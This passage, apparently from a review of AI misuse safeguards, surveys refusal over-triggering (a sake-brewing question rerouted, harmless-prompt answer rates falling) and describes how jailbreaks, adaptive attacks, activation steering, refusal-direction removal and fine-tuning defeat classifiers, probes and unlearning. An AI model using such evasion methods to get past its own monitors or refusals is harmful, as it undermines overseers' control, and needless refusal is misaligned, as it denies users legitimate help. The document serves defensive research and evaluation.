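Here ψₜ contains the activations at token t, W contains a learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anthropic's probe used activations from all the layers because using fewer made it less accurate.

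This takes very little computation, because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an open model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each. A probe on all of them needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

A single token can produce a misleadingly high score, and that would be enough to stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore averaged the raw score z, the part inside the brackets above, over the last M tokens during training:

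$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Averaging scores over a window of about 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token has a raw score of 8 and the 15 before it each have a score of −4. The score of 8 alone corresponds to a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of all 16 is −3.25, or about 4%. Harmful instructions usually continue for many tokens, so their average rises and stays high. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives less weight to older tokens, which requires storing only one number.

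The labels also made training difficult, because each one describes a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin exactly like a harmless one. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious. Training therefore gives the most weight to the tokens with the highest averaged scores. These are usually where the harm appears in a harmful exchange, while in a harmless one they are the worst false alarms, which the probe learns to avoid.

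On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two worked better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes, as defence in depth requires. Two external classifiers had more similar mistakes. In the January 2026 system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and the final score is a nearly equal mix of their scores.

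Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's words more easily than its internal activations. But attackers can still influence activations. *SteeringFrames* (2026) used an altered image to make harmful requests to a small open model look almost the same as harmless ones to a probe that normally separated them.

### Results of the January 2026 system

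The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. It gives computing cost relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
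| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and 29 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic estimates that it needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4, so a developer has little financial reason to leave such a filter out.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Anthropic describes it as an 87% fall from the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But the newer version of the separate classifiers in this table refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement seems to have come before the exchange classifier and the probe were added. The system with the probe refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

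Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The three designs that read the prompt and answer side by side had eight vulnerabilities in total across 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate classifiers, a result this favourable would occur a little less than 5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the first two designs, but changes to the questions and rewards between rounds could also have affected the results. The bounty result also does not rule out another successful attack by outside experts, who broke the cascade after it did well in the same kind of test.

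### How many flags are real attacks

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but a popular model handles a great many exchanges. In ten million exchanges, it produces 5,000 flags. The share of these that are real attacks depends on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are in the traffic:

$$\text{share of flags that are attacks} = \frac{s \times b}{r}$$

Here s is the share of attacks the system catches, b is the base rate, and r is the share of all exchanges it flags. The table assumes that s is 90%.

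| Base rate | Attacks in ten million exchanges | Attacks caught | Share of the 5,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 18% |
| One in 100,000 | 100 | 90 | 1.8% |
| One in a million | 10 | 9 | 0.18% |

The classifier is equally good at catching attacks in every row. In the last row, it is still useful because a flagged exchange is 1,800 times as likely to be an attack as an average one, but 4,991 of the 5,000 flags are false positives.

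An incident at Anthropic roughly shows how low the base rate can be. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model check all of these exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither.

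Even if all 62 were real attacks, the rate would be only about one in two million exchanges. At that rate, ten million exchanges would contain about five attacks, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would mark a real attack. The rate among the public could be quite different, because contractors are not typical users and the model that checked the transcripts may have missed disguised attacks.

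The incident also shows that even a good classifier gives no protection when it is not running. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers could only find the flagged exchanges by going back to the raw transcripts. Sharma and colleagues had a smaller problem of this kind during the 2025 red-teaming, when a software error let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

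When most flags are false, the response to a flag should do little harm to an innocent user. Stopping one answer or passing the request to a weaker model does less harm than closing an account. Repeated flags are better evidence of misuse than a single flag, but a virologist doing legitimate work may also trigger the classifier every day. False positives fall mainly on people with a legitimate interest in the subject, and they led Anthropic to cut the biology blocks on its Fable 5 model by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

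### What disguise costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still receive a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with another, both of which split the request and disguised the answer. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions.

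One likely reason is that the model has to decode the request and encode the answer while solving the problem. A non-expert would have trouble noticing the resulting mistakes. Disguised answers may also be easier to detect. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did better on unfamiliar kinds of attack than on familiar ones. They suggest that some of the unfamiliar attacks made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious.

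This protection is getting weaker as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of harmless scientific questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. The loss was greater on questions that needed reasoning than on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test of longer practical work, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers, so the average does not describe what a successful attacker would lose.

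In the same study, a later automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of test requests, and the model lost almost none of its ability. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that when developers argue that a model is safe to release, they should not assume that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

Attackers may still have to make many attempts, which gives a developer another chance to stop them. In the bounty tests, participants made about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability found in the separate classifiers, and 198,000 for the only one found in the system with a probe. Anthropic suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and updating the classifiers when someone finds a weakness. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, so investigating users works best if the developer can link those accounts.

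### Harmful answers that look like lawful ones

Anthropic's published tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the rules can list many of the forbidden substances and activities. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and criminals ask for much of the same work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) identifies this overlap as a major obstacle to accurate probes. Its monitor uses a small network that tracks activations over time instead of the usual linear probe, and is trained on long records of agents at work. It can therefore consider how a task develops, which can reveal more than any single step.

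Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, a serious problem for agents that read many files. New designs performed better on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across different kinds of conversation. Combining probes with a language model that checks the text gave the best results for the compute used, as it did at Anthropic.

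Better probes cannot fully remove the ambiguity. A program that breaks into a network can be as useful to a company testing its own defences as to a criminal, so a classifier that reads only the exchange may have no evidence of which one is asking.

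## Twelve published defences and four commercial models put to the test

Anthropic built the Constitutional Classifiers and organised most of the published tests of them. Two other studies tested safeguards from many developers, and their results seem to conflict. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported breaking all twelve published defences it tried. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI reported that two of four leading commercial models withstood all 1,500 of its attacks. The studies differed in how much the attackers could learn from failed attempts and in how many safeguards they had to get past.

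### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that research on chat models had neglected the main lesson of the work on image classifiers. People who proposed a defence usually tested it on a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a standard search with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence. To find out whether each defence could be broken at all, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it and gave that attack plenty of computing power.

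Each of their automated attacks repeatedly proposes inputs, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best inputs to produce the next batch. One follows gradients, as attacks on images do, but this is still unreliable for text. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. A third is a genetic algorithm in which a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

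The twelve defences work in four ways:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the trusted parts, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a safety prompt found by optimisation.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks in what the model reads or writes.
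- Secret-knowledge defences set a hidden test. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the detector fails. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it still takes the same actions.

The table shows the best result of the automated attacks. The researchers generally kept each defence's original test, so the table is not a ranking of the defences.

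| Kind of defence | Defence | Threat | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
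| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Every trial |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The adaptive attacks on the two prompting defences often presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required, so drawing the model's attention back to that task did not help.

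Circuit Breakers had stopped nearly all the attack images on Chameleon, but it failed every time against text attacks generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

The attacker does not always need to know how a defence works. The search broke MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Against the filters, however, the search received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product would not normally reveal. The success rates above 90% against filters may therefore overstate what an ordinary user could achieve in the same number of attempts.

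On a subset of the tests, the human contestants collectively solved every case, while the automated search solved 69%. The comparison favours the contestants because only one of them had to succeed in each case. Even so, a defence can withstand an automated attack but fail against a human one.

### Known techniques against four products

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some wrap the harmful request in a story or a document to complete. Others add a claim of authority, invent earlier turns of the conversation, or encode the text. Few of the techniques work alone against a current model, so the researchers combined them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more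 than 100 million possibilities, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical information with few legitimate uses, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested them in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, with the same pass mark. They ran those that passed on all 72 requests, and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

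| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

The expert's combinations worked far more often than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weak domains that random search had found. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model.

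An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders found that it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. On 600 answers that humans also labelled, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The true number of jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows. Nobody checked systematically whether the instructions were correct, so the counts do not measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

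Biology was an exception to the weak results. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, and the expert found none on Grok 4.5 either, after finding ten on the earlier Grok 4.3. In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, suggested that developers had started with biology and so had worked on it longer. The line between harmful and legitimate requests is also clearer in biology than in chemistry. Grok and Gemini's developers evidently know how to build stronger safeguards, so the models' weakness in other domains probably reflects priorities more than ability.

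### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Most attackers need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{combinations tried} \times \text{attempts per combination}$$

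This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Confirming that a remaining combination is reliable takes 103 attempts in all. The estimate also accounts for jailbreaks that are minor variations of one another, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. Outside biology, the estimated cost ranges by domain from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

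Such an estimate is impossible for a model that never failed, but statistics can set a lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 do. An attacker searching at random would then need to try at least about 300 combinations on average, which gives the figure of $14,200. The same figure applies to Fable 5, to GPT-5.6 Sol and to the biology tests that the other two models passed, so one cannot tell from it which safeguard is strongest.

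FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the spread in cost at more than a hundredfold. That figure compares the average for Grok with the lower bound for the two strongest models, which come from different methods. If the careful attacker's cost is used for all the models, the strongest are still at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini. These costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so a beginner could not expect to break Grok for the same amount.

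### What FAR.AI left out

Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers, although all the attacks that broke the twelve defences were of this kind. Their techniques included turning text into pictures of text, but not optimising an image against a model. They tested the models only as chatbots, so the test did not cover prompt injection against agents.

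Withstanding 1,500 prepared attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who keeps learning. Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack had already evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that all of these models can still be broken with enough effort, and that breaking OpenAI's and Anthropic's takes a determined expert weeks.

Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. FAR.AI uses the test to define a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily found version of these techniques should reliably produce usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already have defences that meet this standard. A person refused by one model can try another, so the public's protection depends largely on the weakest widely available model.

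The two studies also tested different kinds of targets. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single defences from research papers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are products with several safeguards, which their developers had improved over more than a year. FAR.AI attacked each product as a whole, so its results do not show how much each safeguard contributed.

The ranking also does not measure how well a model helps lawful users. Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. A developer can make jailbreaks rarer by blocking many topics close to the dangerous ones, but a test made up only of harmful requests does not show how this affects harmless ones.

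### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. They adapt their attacks as they go, so its test resembles a determined attack more closely than FAR.AI's does. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Breaking the first model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the second model's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. By the time the report was published, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

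The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject and the developer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reported about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Recent models from different developers took between 30 minutes and five hours. FAR.AI found the same uneven pattern the following summer, using a different method.

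The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It compared models' resistance in a public contest on attacking AI agents with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the progress in resisting attacks to money and effort spent on defences. Greater capability can even help an attacker, for instance if a model understands a code that the smaller model monitoring it does not.

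*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reported similar results from earlier experiments on classifiers with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Larger models were more robust on some tasks but hardly any more robust on others. On spam detection, one of the better cases, reducing the attack success rate from about 90% to 10% required a model nearly a thousand times as large. Adversarial training worked more predictably. Doubling the computation used for it doubled the computation an attacker needed, although the defender was already using orders of magnitude more than the attacker.

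Gleave concluded at the time that attackers had the advantage. By 2026 he had changed his mind about one problem, stopping chat models from giving long, detailed help with harmful requests. An attacker who wants help with a weapon has to keep a model cooperating coherently over thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing, which is harder than getting one wrong label from an image classifier. He remained pessimistic about subjects such as cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate work look alike.

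### When layers fail together

FAR.AI's main advice to developers is defence in depth, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on the layers failing on different attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. If every attack that defeats one layer defeats the others too, the share is still 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

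Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can account for most of the attacks that get through. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks in total. If 2% of attacks defeat all three and the layers are otherwise independent, about 2.05% of attacks get through, which is 20 times as many as with full independence.

If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three layers, getting past all three by luck takes 1,000 attempts on average. The average falls to about 30 if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt and can combine a solution to one layer with a solution to the next. A developer can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocked the request.

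Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through when several filters guarded the same model. The three filters whose design is public were all small language models trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that even quite different layers turn out to be fairly correlated, although more variety should reduce the overlap. He preferred a few strong layers to many weak ones. Probes are a particular concern because an attack that changes the model's activations may defeat both the probe and the model's refusal. Anthropic's probe and text classifier tended to make different mistakes on recorded attacks, but an attacker who targets both would look for the mistakes they share.

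Asked to choose only two layers, Gleave picked a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answer, and training that makes the model reason about whether to refuse. In FAR.AI's experience, a jailbroken model's reasoning usually still describes the harmful thing it is about to do, so the training helps the monitor by giving it more reasoning to read.

### Refusals with more than one support

The same idea of redundancy can apply inside the model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that refusal in current models fails open, like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. They looked for the cause in the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's activations that can be estimated as

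$$r = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

where the two terms are the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing this direction from the activations h at every step,

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\, r$$

made four open models answer harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. Six different kinds of jailbreak also weakened the same direction, by up to 83%. The models had other features connected with refusal, but these were not enough once the main one had gone.

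Coalson and Hong's training method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it, which forces the model to develop a replacement. The method runs for ten rounds, each time finding a new direction and removing it along with the earlier ones. It also trains the model to answer harmless prompts as the original model did.

They tested the method on five open models with between 2 billion and 14 billion weights. Averaged over the six jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on the original models and 1.6% on the retrained ones. With four competing training methods, the rate was between 2.1% and 11.1%, though the new method's lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. In one retrained model, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When the training removed only the latest direction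 in each round, that share reached 97%, so removing the directions together made the refusals independent.

The training made the models less helpful to lawful users. On 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the share answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, averaged over the five models. After the training, one attack that disguises the request still worked 21.5% of the time on one of the models.

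Three of the six attacks were optimised against each retrained model, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But none was designed around this particular defence, and no contest was held for human attackers. Circuit Breakers also looked strong at a similar stage. The results are good evidence that refusal training can improve, and that its weakness comes partly from how models happen to learn it. An adaptive attack that tries to suppress all the directions together would show how much of the improvement lasts.

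### From effort to risk

Success rates, dollars and hours do not show whether a safeguard is good enough for a model to be released. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to decide this. It recommends shared benchmarks that include false positives. It also recommends reporting results separately for each version of a product, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

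*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate risk from an attacker's effort. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covers beginners with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first hires a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how much time each person spends evading the safeguards. Testers who trigger a ban keep their accounts, since otherwise they would spend much of the test opening new ones. Instead, the developer adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how long it takes to get round a ban. The resulting curve shows how much extra time an attacker needs for any number of answers.

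The next step is to estimate the yearly harm from this kind of attack:

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer estimates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds, which must stay below a threshold set in advance.

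The red team's curve enters through p(t). If an attacker needs time t to get a set of answers from an unguarded model, and extra time E to evade the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}(t + E) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(t)$$

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt, and eight give up after 30 days and two after 120. If the safeguards double the time needed for every answer, someone who spends 120 days with the guarded model gets as far as they would in 60 days with an unguarded one.

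| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 120 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 2% | 0.048 |
| Unguarded model | 1% | 10% | 0.280 |
| Guarded model | 0.2% | 3% | 0.076 |

The unguarded model adds 0.232 expected successes a year and the guarded model adds 0.028, so the safeguards remove 88% of the added risk even though they can be evaded.

A universal jailbreak changes this calculation, because the attacker has to find it only once. If it takes seven days to find and then works on every request, someone with 120 days still gets 113 days of full help. Seven hours of expert work is therefore a modest barrier to a project lasting months, although the UK AI Security Institute expects a beginner to need far longer. Safeguards that force the attacker to keep finding new jailbreaks can add much more time. The developer in Clymer and colleagues'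 example bans suspicious accounts, buys jailbreaks from the people who find them, and retrains the system every day on the ones it has discovered.

Testing also continues after release, because anyone can use a jailbreak once it is published. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless, and the estimated risk took three months to cross the threshold. A developer who can respond within one month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

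Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed, and an error in any of these estimates affects the result. The argument also works badly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, because the harm could occur before the developer reacts.

It also depends on the developer keeping control of the model, so it does not cover open-weight models. FAR.AI tests each leading open-weight release and, according to The Cognitive Revolution, has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

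## Deep Ignorance: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and safety classifiers leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep users from reaching it. If capability removal succeeds, no jailbreak can extract that knowledge, because the model does not have it.

This protection could also survive fine-tuning, in which someone downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often fewer. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model would resist fine-tuning for longer if its original training data had left out the dangerous material.

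### A word list and a classifier

The study used WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. WMDP-Bio is a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, such as how researchers modify viruses. It comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract specialist terms from these papers, then searched every training document for them. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the main training text. A small classifier could then sort the other documents by whether they were really about the dangerous subjects. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, including ordinary biology papers. Running both stages on all the text took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

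The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialised text. The "strong" filter removed every document the word list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

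### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately so the model could not compare the options. Random guessing gives 25% on both tests. The last column averages four general tests, including MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

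| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Subtracting the score for guessing gives a better idea of how much knowledge is left:

$$\text{share left} = \frac{\text{filtered score} - 25\%}{\text{unfiltered score} - 25\%}$$

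On the multiple-choice test, the strong filter left 58% and the weak one left 50%. On the second test, the strong filter left nothing and the weak one left 16%. The second test is probably the better guide, because a model can sometimes rule out wrong multiple-choice options without knowing the subject. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

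These models were far less capable than commercial ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered version got about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that scored every training document for harmfulness. Removing documents that scored above a chosen threshold lowered the model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. By the formula above, two-thirds of the knowledge remained, so this filter was much less thorough than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

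The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a classifier. In an advance test on artificial documents, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet best separated harmful from harmless text, but it was too expensive to run on all the data. When Chen and colleagues used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

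### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on two passes through the WMDP-Bio papers, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, including the retraining method Circuit Breakers.

Even harmless fine-tuning can undo some safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made Circuit Breakers ineffective, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology stayed the same. Many companies fine-tune open models and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

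A model that withstands 10,000 steps may still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. Each attack took 17 hours on two leading chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. It used 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the amount used to train the model, and anyone who could run this attack could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good data to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material could be even harder to collect, but nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

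The researchers also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, possibly because the false papers still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

### Facts supplied in the context

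A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular paper, but not without it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such papers itself.

Deep Ignorance argues that giving a filtered model a search tool adds little danger, because a person who can do that can also search. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a long project. A novice may find the right papers and still be unable to understand them, combine them or work out why an experiment failed, and a capable model could help with all three.

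Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from answering even when it was given the abstract, so the two methods address different weaknesses. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

The same weakness can be useful in a closed model, because the developer could leave sensitive facts out of the weights and let vetted researchers connect the model to a database that contains them.

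### Erasing knowledge after training

Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, so a developer would prefer to remove knowledge from a finished one. This is called unlearning. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. In simplified form, it adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_{\text{keep}}) - h_0(x_{\text{keep}})\|^2$$

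where h is the activations of the model being changed, h₀ those of the original model, u a random direction, and c and α constants. The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless pattern. The second keeps the activations on other text as they were.

A model treated this way scores badly on dangerous questions, but it may only have lost access to the knowledge. If retraining restores the ability much sooner than a model new to the subject could learn it, the method suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

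Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made this comparison with medicine as the unwanted subject. They measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. RMU initially made the model worse at this than filtering did, but the effect began to disappear almost immediately once this training started. For models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing RMU took a third less text than undoing a filter that removed whole documents.

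### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford mainly proposed filtering individual tokens. A news story about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole story. Their classifier marks the medical passages, using the text on both sides, since "virus" means different things in virology and computer security. Training then either ignores the marked tokens when it adjusts the weights or replaces them with a blank.

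Replacing the filtered tokens worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Undoing the token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, an unlearning method.

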